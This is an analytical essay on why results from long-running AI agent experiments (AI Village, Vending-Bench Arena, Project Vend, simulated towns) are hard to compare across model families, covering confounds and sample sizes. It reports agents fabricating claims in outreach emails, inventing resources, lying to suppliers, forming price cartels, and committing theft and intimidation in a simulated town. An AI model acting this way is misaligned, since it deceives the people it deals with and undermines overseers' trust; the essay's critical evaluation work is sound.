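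After the chat was closed to the public, viewers could no longer advise the agents directly, but they still had an influence. Tekofsky notes that Village viewers often later served as the agents' customers and readers. If they already had a favorite agent, its sales and subscriptions would partly reflect its popularity with them. This affects the claim that Claude agents lead on real-world goals, because two of Claude's best results were merchandise sales and newsletter subscribers.

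Operators also sent reminders to agents that stopped working. Kozobarich describes a period in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had short, technically broken sessions. It kept promising progress and then quit 80 minutes early. Only repeated reminders got it back to work.

Without those nudges, observers might well have concluded that Claude agents neglect their goals. The nudges also respond to idleness, so an agent that stops working gets a reminder, but one that spends weeks filling in an irrelevant spreadsheet presumably doesn't. This would hide some of Sonnet 4.5's neglect but not the kind that Tekofsky reports in o3 and GPT-5. A fairer comparison would measure how long each agent worked on its assigned goal before a person or an automatic message reminded it.

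Agents don't always accept what operators tell them. In one case Kozobarich describes, agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when humans told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting. A model therefore has to interpret a staff message like any other text, and the same message may correct one agent but not another.

### Rules that followed the incidents

During outreach for the poverty and game-development goals in late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. Most of the messages contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. For another goal, the organizers asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and the agents sent thank-you emails that some people regarded as spam. These and other incidents led the organizers to add the rule against unsolicited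 messages.

The emails are decent evidence that those Claude agents would make false claims to promote a project. The agents had not been told to do whatever it takes, and real people received some of the messages. That makes it harder to blame the fabrications on Vending-Bench's prompt alone. But the emails came from a few agents that shared a chat and read one another's success stories, so the 300 emails shouldn't be counted as independent decisions to lie.

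After the change in guidance, the number of emails a model sent was no longer a good measure of its habits. If a new Claude version sends no unsolicited messages, it may be more considerate than its predecessors, or it may just be following the rule. Tekofsky writes that agents in late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier ones. Better models are a plausible reason, but some of the improvement may come from the organizers preventing the situations in which earlier agents had lied.

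The operators also intervened during an earlier goal, in which the agents designed an experiment and recruited 39 human participants. They stopped the agents from unintentionally misleading people about payment and ethics board approval. This was clearly the right decision, but the record therefore doesn't show what the agents would have told participants without the intervention.

A rule can reduce performance as well as misconduct. In a 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents were banned from contacting strangers and hesitated to create social media accounts. They put more effort into showing that their donation links were genuine than into finding donors. The 2025 agents had raised $2,000 before the ban, with help from people in the chat. The lower total in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence that newer models are worse at raising money, and equally weak evidence for comparing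 an older Claude agent with a newer GPT agent.

### Other agents' mistakes

While the agents were organizing the event in the park, o3 announced that it had a contact list of 93 people. The list didn't exist, but the other agents came to believe in it too. Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours as a result, which is at least four days of work at two hours a day.

This is one of the main pieces of evidence that OpenAI agents distract others. O3 invented the list, and according to Tekofsky it habitually produced placeholder data and then forgot that the data was fake. But the amount of time lost also depended on the other agents. If one of them had insisted on opening the list before planning around it, the mistake might have wasted only a few minutes. A count of the agents that mentioned the list would show the same hallucination in several model families, although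 it came only from o3.

In another brainstorming session, Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 turned this into a scavenger hunt for humans. Other agents called the ideas brilliant and added to them. O3 immediately began a flowchart for the data and planned an analytics dashboard. Kozobarich says the plan got out of hand in five minutes.

O3's tendency toward data and procedures shows here, but agents from other model families also encouraged it. A global scavenger hunt with sensor readings arguably needs a database. Measuring how much o3 turns to spreadsheets on its own would require giving it a goal without other agents that keep proposing new things to record.

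Other agents can also ruin the result of an agent that has done nothing unusual. In a game with secret saboteurs, DeepSeek mistook odd indentation in GPT-5's code for a coded message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. This would count against GPT-5 in a table of eliminations, even though its only mistake was the untidy indentation.

Arena contests have the same problem. In a summer 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be punished.

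Both models broke the agreement, but Opus did so only after Sol had. GPT-5.5's behavior also varied with the models it played against. It took part in price cartels in Andon Labs' April 2026 tests, but it accepted no invitation to collude in the five games the company reported in June, in which only Fable 5 proposed collusion. With so few games, the difference could be due to chance, or it could be because the proposal and the competitor making it were different.

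### Running the agents apart

In the Village's original gaming contest, agents announced in the shared chat which games they were winning. Other agents switched to those games and ended up with higher totals than they would have had alone. When the organizers repeated the contest without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stayed with the first game it found.

A score in the original contest therefore depended partly on the model's skill and partly on whether it read and used other agents' tips. An agent that found a good game early helped its rivals by talking about it. The rerun is evidence that the chat changed what agents did, but Tekofsky doesn't give scores by model, so we can't tell whether Claude Opus 4 would still have won.

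The organizers have also given some Village goals to a single agent. Tekofsky reports that a lone agent is typically about as effective as the whole Village, which had up to 11 agents at the time. The others may duplicate one another's work, or their help may roughly offset the time they waste.

It also makes individual credit hard to interpret. If Claude builds a website while GPT and Gemini write supporting documents, Claude gets credit for the main achievement. But if GPT could have built a similar site alone, Claude's achievement partly reflects that it started first. One agent's contribution can displace another's, which makes the claim that Claude agents lead harder to support, especially on collaborative goals.

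Solo runs would test that claim well because they remove both the displacement and the distractions. The test would need several models from each family, each working alone on the same goals from blank notes. Tekofsky mentions only a few solo runs and doesn't compare the families. She warns that the strongest agents may be more capable alone than they appear in the group.

### Claude agents in the mixed town

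Emergence World provides the clearest evidence that other agents affect how an agent behaves. Claude agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, but they turned to intimidation and theft in the town that mixed all four models. The mixed town had 352 crimes, and the count leveled off when seven of its ten agents died. Grok agents committed violations at a much lower rate there than in the all-Grok town.

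Akkil and colleagues suggest that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from others in order to compete or survive, and conclude that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem instead of the model. That goes a little too far, because a model that never retaliated or stole would presumably be peaceful around any other agents. The mixed town does show that agents that commit no crimes among other Claude agents may still commit them elsewhere.

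A simple model shows how the same tendencies can produce both results. Suppose each agent starts *a* crimes a day without provocation and commits *b* more for every crime it suffers. Each crime has one victim, so in a town where all agents are alike, an agent suffers as many crimes on average as it commits. Its daily crimes *c* then satisfy

*c* = *a* + *bc*, which gives *c* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

Let a peaceful model have *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5. It never starts a fight, but it retaliates half the time. Let a violent model have *a* = 1 and the same *b*. If half the agents in a mixed town run on each model and victims are chosen at random, the daily crimes per agent are:

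| Model | Town of its own kind | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 0 | 0.5 |
| Violent | 2 | 1.5 |

The peaceful model commits more crimes in a mixed town than in a town of its own, and the violent model commits fewer, although neither model's tendencies have changed. We can't observe how readily the peaceful model retaliates in its own town, because nobody there provokes it. Small differences in *b* can also have large effects. With *a* = 1, raising *b* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the crime rate from 5 to 10.

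Retaliation is only one possible explanation. Agents might also imitate their neighbors, or steal because others have taken the credits they need to survive. Grok's violations fell much more steeply than in this example, so something else probably contributed.

### Why ten agents are not ten observations

Because agents in one town react to one another, ten of them provide fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence about their model. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ*, which measures how much more alike agents in the same town are than agents running on the same model in different towns. For *n* agents in a town, the effective number of independent observations is

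*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 1.8. If the agents' behavior is perfectly correlated, it is 1. In that case, running more towns would provide further evidence about how the model behaves from run to run, but adding more agents to the same town would not.

When the agents run on different models, one model's results can also depend on which others are in the lineup. In the September 2026 Arena games, a price cut by GPT-6 Sol could raise its own balance and lower those of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Repeating that lineup a hundred more times would give a precise estimate of how Opus 5.5 does against Sol and Grok 4.7, but wouldn't show how it does against other models.

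## Changes of model and software during a run

An experiment that lasts for months rarely keeps the same components throughout. The operators may replace the model with a newer one, or the provider may let a different model answer some requests. Engineers keep changing the scaffold. The people who buy an agent's T-shirts or donate to its fundraiser may lose interest. Any of these changes can alter an agent's behavior, even though its name stays the same.

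These changes differ in how easy they are to notice. An *announced model swap* appears in the operators' account of the experiment. A *silent substitution*, in which a provider uses another model without telling the customer, may leave no trace. A *scaffold update* usually appears in a list of software changes that few observers read. Changes in the outside world often show up only in the results, where they look like changes in the agent.

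### A shop that got a new model and new tools

In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent nicknamed Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran an office shop for about a month in the spring of 2025. It could search the web, keep notes, send emails, chat with customers and change prices. Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

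In its report on the second phase, from December 2025, Anthropic could show that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then Claudius had moved to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. But several other things had changed over the same months:

- Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, payment links, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.
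- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.
- A manager agent called Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.
- Another agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise.
- The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London.

Anthropic concedes that there is no clean line between the two phases, because work on the setup never stopped.

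Any of these changes could have raised profits. An agent that always sees the purchase price should be less likely to sell below it, whichever model it runs on. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the scaffold. It blamed many of the early mistakes on missing tools and prompts, and it counts the forced price checks among the most effective later changes. But it based this judgment on watching everything change together. Separating the causes would require running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, and no such comparison appears to be public. Wall Street Journal reporters tried the setups from both phases, but those setups differed in both model and scaffold.

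Even the effect of a single addition is hard to isolate. After Anthropic added a manager, Seymour Cash, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager. Better prompts also discouraged discounts, and Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of asking for them.

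Claudius and Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic compares this to a tendency it had already described in Claude 4 models, and says that more aggressive prompting eventually stopped the exchanges. An observer who arrived after the prompts changed might have attributed the difference to a newer version of Claude.

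Despite all the changes, Claudius was so eager to please in both phases that employees could talk it into bad deals. In the second phase, it and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law has prohibited since 1958. A habit that persists through new versions, tools and instructions is better evidence of a lasting trait than one that appears in a single setup. But every version in the shop was a Claude model, so the shop can't show whether the trait is specific to Claude. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful causes the problem, and other developers train their models to be helpful too.

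Andon Labs also ran other real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives combined sales of more than $14,000 for seven machines and six models, so the total can't be credited to any one machine or model.

The company's radio stations raise a similar problem. It gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a station each, with the same starting prompt and $20, and left them on air for six months. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that "four entirely different personalities emerged", but the stations apparently moved to newer model versions during the run, so each family name covers more than one model.

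Such a swap could be useful evidence. If a station kept its character after a new model version took over, that character might come from the model family, or from the notes and programming the new version inherited.

### Another model behind the same name

Some Claude models come with *classifiers*, separate systems that check requests for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a two-stage process in which a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and a second model evaluates the requests the probe flags.

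According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice when this substitution happens, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back.

Developers who use the model through the API get a refusal by default and have to turn the fallback on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response then includes the name of the model that answered. Later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, after which the API may try the original model again.

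The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, which matters for a long-running agent because it rereads what it saves. Suppose a village agent on Opus 5 reads about a software exploit and saves a summary in its memory file. The next session's prompt contains the summary, so the classifier may flag it again. The agent could alternate between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for weeks while still being named Opus 5 in the chat. Without the fallback, it would get empty responses and might look as if it had given up.

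There is no sign that this has affected any results from the Village or the shops. An agent selling cola should rarely trigger a cybersecurity classifier, but a Village agent with a terminal and open internet access is more likely to trigger one.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026, some requests to Claude Fable 5 about advanced AI development went to a less capable model without notice. The only disclosure was in a 319-page safety document. Within days of the release, Anthropic promised to make the switch visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

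Even a recorded switch can be easy to miss. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes what happened when evaluators ran Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. The classifiers flagged about 35 percent of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Claude Code, the scaffold, recorded this in a separate log event and not in the answer. These were the pass rates:

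| Model and tasks | Passed |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it did alone | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, both together | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% |

The 5-point gap between the first two rows doesn't measure how much the substitution reduced performance, because the classifiers mostly flagged science questions, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. The combined rate of 22.0 percent implies that Opus 4.8 took over in about 15 percent of tasks, not the reported 35 percent, so tasks were probably counted differently for the two figures.

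A safeguard can have a large effect in one field while barely changing a model's average score. When the testing company Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, the overall index fell from 75.1 to 74.9 percent, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent.

Replacing one Claude model with another mainly confuses claims about versions, but substituting another developer's model would undermine claims about families. According to a summary by the Japanese company TIMEWELL, Anthropic accused Moonshot in September 2026 of silently forwarding some users' Kimi requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. The accusation comes from a competitor, and China's foreign ministry called it a smear. If it is true, some of the behavior attributed to Kimi agents could be Claude's. Researchers with enough hardware can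 rule this out for Kimi K3 by running the model themselves, because Moonshot has released its weights.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Users of coding agents often complain that an agent got worse after an update, and they usually blame the model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested how much changes to the scaffold alone can affect an agent. They ran the same model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold, on the same 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

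The share of bugs solved didn't improve significantly over the 35 releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. But later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Someone who compared only an early and a late release might have concluded that the model had become more long-winded, although the model hadn't changed.

The study's evidence is stronger on cost than on solve rate. With 50 tasks and a solve rate around one half, the standard error for a single release is about 7 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed modest gains. Releases that mainly added features did tend to solve more bugs (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that the software sometimes improved and then got worse again. The study also covers only one scaffold in detail.

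Changes to the code that manages context and to the code that passes text to and from the model were the most likely to coincide with worse results. In every case of deterioration that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined, the change had passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed with it.

Both parts matter more in a run lasting months, where a release that doubles token use would also cause more compactions.

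Such updates are frequent and can install automatically. The five coding scaffolds in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At those rates, an agent that always uses the latest release would run on roughly 50 to 630 versions in eight months. The Village has run a Claude agent in Claude Code, which wasn't among the five. Unless the organizers kept it on one release, its scaffold may have changed many times under the same label.

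### Two fundraisers a year apart

The Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and $510 in 2026. Tekofsky rejects the conclusion that the newer models were worse at raising money. The organizers had aimed for the best available models and a similar number of hours, and the newer agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were interested. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, when the chat was still open to them. By 2026, many people were using AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less of a novelty.

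A drop in audience size can outweigh a rise in the donation rate. Suppose 1,000 people followed the agents in 2025, 4 percent of them donated, and the average gift was $50. The agents would have raised $2,000. If 170 people followed in 2026, 6 percent donated, and the average gift was the same, the newer agents would have raised only $510, even though their donation rate was 50 percent higher.

The agents had also just spent a week on social networks for AIs, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. With a different goal the week before, they might have aimed it at people instead.

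Comparing agents from different years also weakens claims about model families. Tekofsky says Claude Sonnet agents are good at social media and GPT agents are bad at it. She contrasts the hundreds of Twitter followers that Sonnet 3.7 gained in 2025 with the barely ten that GPT-5.4 gained in 2026. But the audience for AI agents and the rules on contacting strangers had both changed between those runs. The comparison would be more convincing if a Sonnet agent and a GPT agent had opened accounts in the same week.

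### Do OpenAI agents keep returning to spreadsheets?

A claim about a family should hold for versions that played no part in forming it. Tekofsky based the claim that OpenAI agents neglect their goals for spreadsheets largely on o3 and GPT-5, which did so "for weeks on end". Her reports describe other OpenAI models too:

| Version | What it did in the Village |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Kept falling asleep |
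| GPT-4.1 | Kept looping |
| o3 | Left goals for spreadsheets; invented resources |
| GPT-5 | Left goals for spreadsheets |
| GPT-5.2 | Showed neither of o3's problems |
| GPT-5.4 | Repeatedly searched the Village's history |

GPT-5.2 is weaker counterevidence than it looks because OpenAI released it in December 2025, the last month Tekofsky's review covers, so it had little time to spend weeks on a spreadsheet. GPT-5.4 is a better test, and nothing in Tekofsky's account of the 2026 fundraiser suggests that it had a spreadsheet habit. The literal claim therefore fits two versions.

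A broader claim, that GPT agents neglect their goals, would cover sleeping, looping, filling in spreadsheets and searching old messages. Tekofsky calls GPT-5.4's searches a new type of busywork. But the claim would also fit other model families. Claude Opus once joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments, and Kimi K2.6 spent part of the 2026 fundraiser waiting. To show that GPT agents are worse, someone would have to define goal neglect in advance and measure how much time each agent spends on it.

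The scaffold also affects the form of the busywork. GPT-5.4 could repeatedly search the Village's history only because the organizers had added a tool for it. Their automatic nudge for idle agents may encourage such searches, since an agent that keeps searching doesn't look idle.

The organizers can bring back retired agents to check whether the models changed or the Village did. They could give o3 a current goal in the current scaffold, with blank notes. If it still went back to spreadsheets, the improvement since then would probably be due to the newer models.

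### Lying and collusion from release to release

The claim that Claude models lie and collude in shops while GPT models do not can be checked against more releases than any of the other claims. These are the reports on Andon Labs' simulated shops:

| Version | Reported conduct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Declined to collude, on ethical grounds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Joined a cartel organized by Opus 4.6 |
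| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed cartels; lied about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often; no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proposed collusion; lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Agreed to a price floor; invented supplier bids |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers; decided against collusion |
| GPT-5.2 | Joined the cartel organized by Opus 4.6 |
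| GPT-5.5 | Joined cartels in April 2026; accepted no invitations in June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied |

Much of the Claude family's reputation for bending the rules comes from Opus 4.6. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying from other suppliers. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 got all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The rivals included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so three model families took part in the cartel. But the headline of TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* names only "Claude" as bending the rules.

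The next few Claude releases did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs found no lying by Opus 4.8, though one Opus 4.8 agent raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent after agreeing to a cartel. Opus 4.8 agents also often threatened competitors with a price war if they left the agreed price. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs called Fable 5 a partial step back. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

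The difference in collusion is only partly due to how much the models communicate. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

The good reputation of GPT models came largely from GPT-5.5. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) repeats a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the model had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in this comparison, and "clean" can only describe how GPT-5.5 treated suppliers and customers, since it joined price cartels in Andon Labs' tests that month.

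In July, GPT-5.6 Sol provided a counterexample to any general claim that GPT models don't collude. It proposed the price floor that it later undercut by a cent, and it promised its rivals that they would all sell out at a profit within days, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026).

Even so, some coverage presented Claude as the main culprit. The Japanese site TechFeed summarizes an article with a headline about Claude Opus 5 colluding with rivals to win the simulation. But by TechFeed's figures, Sol won that contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 set the record of $11,182 while running a shop alone, with no competitors to collude with. TechRepublic and Vending Times present that figure as a result of the competition, which makes it look as if Claude had profited from collusion.

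Collusion doesn't distinguish the GPT family from the Claude family, because models from both colluded. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each took part in price-fixing at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to, but Opus 4.8 colluded. Andon Labs found no lying by Opus 4.8, whereas Opus 5.5 did lie. Grouping collusion and lying under a single label such as "misconduct" therefore hides what changed between releases.

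Lying is more consistent within the Claude family. Since Opus 4.6, Andon Labs or news reports have described lies by every Claude version in the table except Opus 4.8. Among GPT models, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and GPT-5.6 Sol misled its partners, but GPT-6 Astra had a clean record and GPT-5.5 a mostly clean one. This is some evidence for a family difference, at least in 2026, but it is weaker than the number of versions suggests because closely related releases probably share much of their training. Recording only whether a version lied also treats one lie in a year of trading the same as a hundred, and versions with more runs have more chances to be caught.

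According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. That can be true of Anthropic's own tests even if Opus 5 invented bids in a shop test that rewarded only making money. A ranking of model versions by honesty on one test may therefore not hold on another.

Andon Labs usually tests a new release in the Arena against other new releases, which makes the Claude versions hard to compare. Opus 4.6 played against GPT-5.2, Fable 5 against GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. A fairer test would keep two opponents fixed and give the third slot to each Claude version in turn, then do the same with GPT versions. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so the fixed opponents would need public weights so that researchers could keep running them.

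## Few runs and selected runs

Even with fixed opponents, a single Arena game can't show how a model usually behaves. Most public claims about long-running agents rest on one to a dozen runs per model, and sometimes the experimenters chose which run to publish. A reported difference between two models can therefore come from luck or selective reporting.

### What counts as one observation

Statistical tests usually assume that observations don't influence each other. Agents in the same simulated town do, so only separate towns count as independent observations. The Gemini town, with 683 crimes, is therefore one observation, and the Claude town, with none, is another.

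A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models behave alike. Treating each crime as an observation would give a tiny p-value for 683 against 0, but this would only confirm that the two published towns differed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that a small p-value from two single runs of coding agents describes those runs and can't establish that the methods behind them differ.

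*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested how conversation affects copies of one model. Each run had eight copies, which differed only in a private briefing about how to divide a budget. In some runs the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they didn't talk. All of them answered ten personality questions, unrelated to the budget, before and after.

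The agents that talked changed their answers more than those that didn't, by about 0.18 points per personality trait. The difference is small, but in one of the two budget scenarios, all eight runs with conversation showed more change than any of the five runs without it.

Agents that wrote to themselves for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of the extra change, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Much of the drift may therefore come from producing a lot of text rather than from other agents. Drift could also push agents in different directions, so it doesn't prove that agents in the same run become alike. But they share a history, which is enough reason for Zheng and colleagues to count each group as one observation.

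The 12 Village agents in Tekofsky's chat analysis ran on 12 different models, for between 2 and 286 hours each. With only one instance of each model, the analysis can't show how much instances of the same model vary, however long each one ran.

### The spread in the original Vending-Bench

The 2025 Vending-Bench results are old, but they show how much runs of one model can differ. Backlund and Petersson give these figures for four models, which all started with $500:

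| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Runs that gained money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

Sonnet's two unsuccessful runs must have ended with between $476 and $500, so the other three averaged about $3,375. The overall average of $2,218 describes neither group well. Sonnet earned more on average than o3-mini but made money less often.

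Gemini 1.5 Flash made a modest profit on average, but four of its five runs failed within a few days without a sale. Those four must have ended with between $476 and $500, so the fifth ended with roughly $860 to $955. Without the fifth run, the model's average would be below its starting balance.

Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst run are both exactly $273.70, with 118 units sold. Five separate runs are unlikely to match to the cent, so these figures probably come from a single run, although the paper reports five runs for every model. Including this model lowers the correlation between full context windows and failing sales from 0.81 to 0.17, so the paper's finding of no clear correlation may depend on one run.

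The human participant also played only once, ending with $844. That ranks the human first by worst run, ahead of Sonnet, but Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. A single run has a 50 percent chance of falling below the player's median, while the worst of five runs has a 97 percent chance.

### What five runs can show

The *standard deviation* measures how far individual runs typically fall from their average. For *n* runs with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual 95 percent interval for the model's true average is

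*m* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *t* depends on the number of runs. With five runs *t* is 2.78, so the interval is the average plus or minus 1.24 standard deviations. If a model's profits have a standard deviation of $2,000, five runs determine its average to within about $2,480 either way.

*Power* is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent threshold, each model needs about

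*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

runs, where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. For a difference of one standard deviation, this gives 15.7. Having to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs raises the number to about 17. With five runs per model, the chance of detecting such a difference is below 30 percent. Five runs are enough only when the models are about two standard deviations apart.

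Suppose again that the standard deviation is $2,000. Gemini 4 Carbon led GPT-6 Astra on Vending-Bench 2 by $969, and confirming a true gap of that size would take about 70 runs of each model. Confirming a true gap of $245, the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, would take more than 1,000 runs of each.

Cost is the main reason for small samples. At $810 per run, 17 runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $14,000. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on the mostly short runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because including it would have cost about $20,000 more. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test in which models build customer-service agents, ran each combination once for similar reasons.

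### When profits are skewed

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, that results follow a bell curve, that both models have the same standard deviation, and that the researcher chose the comparison in advance. Separate runs of a solo shop should be independent. Profits often don't follow a bell curve, because an agent can lose little more than its starting money but can earn many times that amount. Runs that fail early also cluster near the bottom.

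Suppose a hypothetical model, similar to Gemini 1.5 Flash, ends with $955 in 20 percent of its runs and $476 in the rest, so its true average is $572. If a researcher runs it five times, there is a 33 percent chance that every run ends at $476. The standard deviation would then be zero, and the 95 percent confidence interval would contain only $476, which is not the true average. Over many such experiments, the interval would contain the true average only about two times in three.

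A single extreme run can also dominate an average. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 paid $9,000 for a membership in one run, which adds $1,800 per run to an average over five. The model's thirtyfold higher payments to fraudulent wholesalers may therefore not reflect a typical run.

Publishing every run would help readers see whether an average combines two kinds of outcome. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models as online merchants for five simulated years each. Its chart shows every run as a dot and gives the number that went bankrupt. Four of the models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

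Fan and colleagues also removed most of the chance from the simulated world. Customers follow a fixed demand model, and rules determine the suppliers' prices, while a language model only words the replies. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome come entirely from the agent and not from chance. That goes too far, because a model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same model can end differently in an identical market.

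Researchers can also use an *exact permutation test*, which doesn't assume the results follow a bell curve. Its p-value is the share of all possible assignments of model labels to runs that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. With five runs per model there are 252 assignments, so if every run of one model beats every run of the other, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.8 percent. With three runs per model there are only 20, so the p-value can't fall below 10 percent however large the gap is. Zheng and colleagues hit this limit in a supplementary experiment and labeled its result exploratory.

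### Many short tasks or one long one

Studies of ordinary agent benchmarks report different amounts of variation between reruns. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeated its full evaluation three times for two models. The scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points, and the models' ranks did not change.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports much larger swings. On an expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in the first run and 0.10 in the third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 in the first and 0.70 in the third. Which family looks more capable therefore depends on which of these runs is observed. This task was selected to illustrate variance, so scores on most tasks probably vary less.

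The number of tasks explains much of the disagreement. An agent that solves a task half the time scores either 0 or 100 percent on it in each run, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Over 500 such independent tasks, good and bad luck largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average score is about 2 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on a 500-task coding benchmark. Luck doesn't average out this way over a year in a simulated shop, because everything that happens affects the same bank balance.

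Averaging over tasks also explains why the bell curve fits coding scores better. Bjarnason and colleagues checked twelve sets of ten coding scores and found eleven consistent with it. They calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. Their table lists a single run per agent as enough for large differences, but that works only if someone has already measured the spread.

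On four research tasks, including one about estimating redshifts in astronomy, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42 percent of the setups finished in some runs but not in others. Among genuine attempts, differences between setups explained 46 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same setup explained the other 54 percent. The reliability *r* of a single run is therefore 0.46. The reliability of an average over *k* runs is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which rises to 0.81 for five runs. Five runs would be fairly informative on those tasks, though results from a shop could vary more or less than these did.

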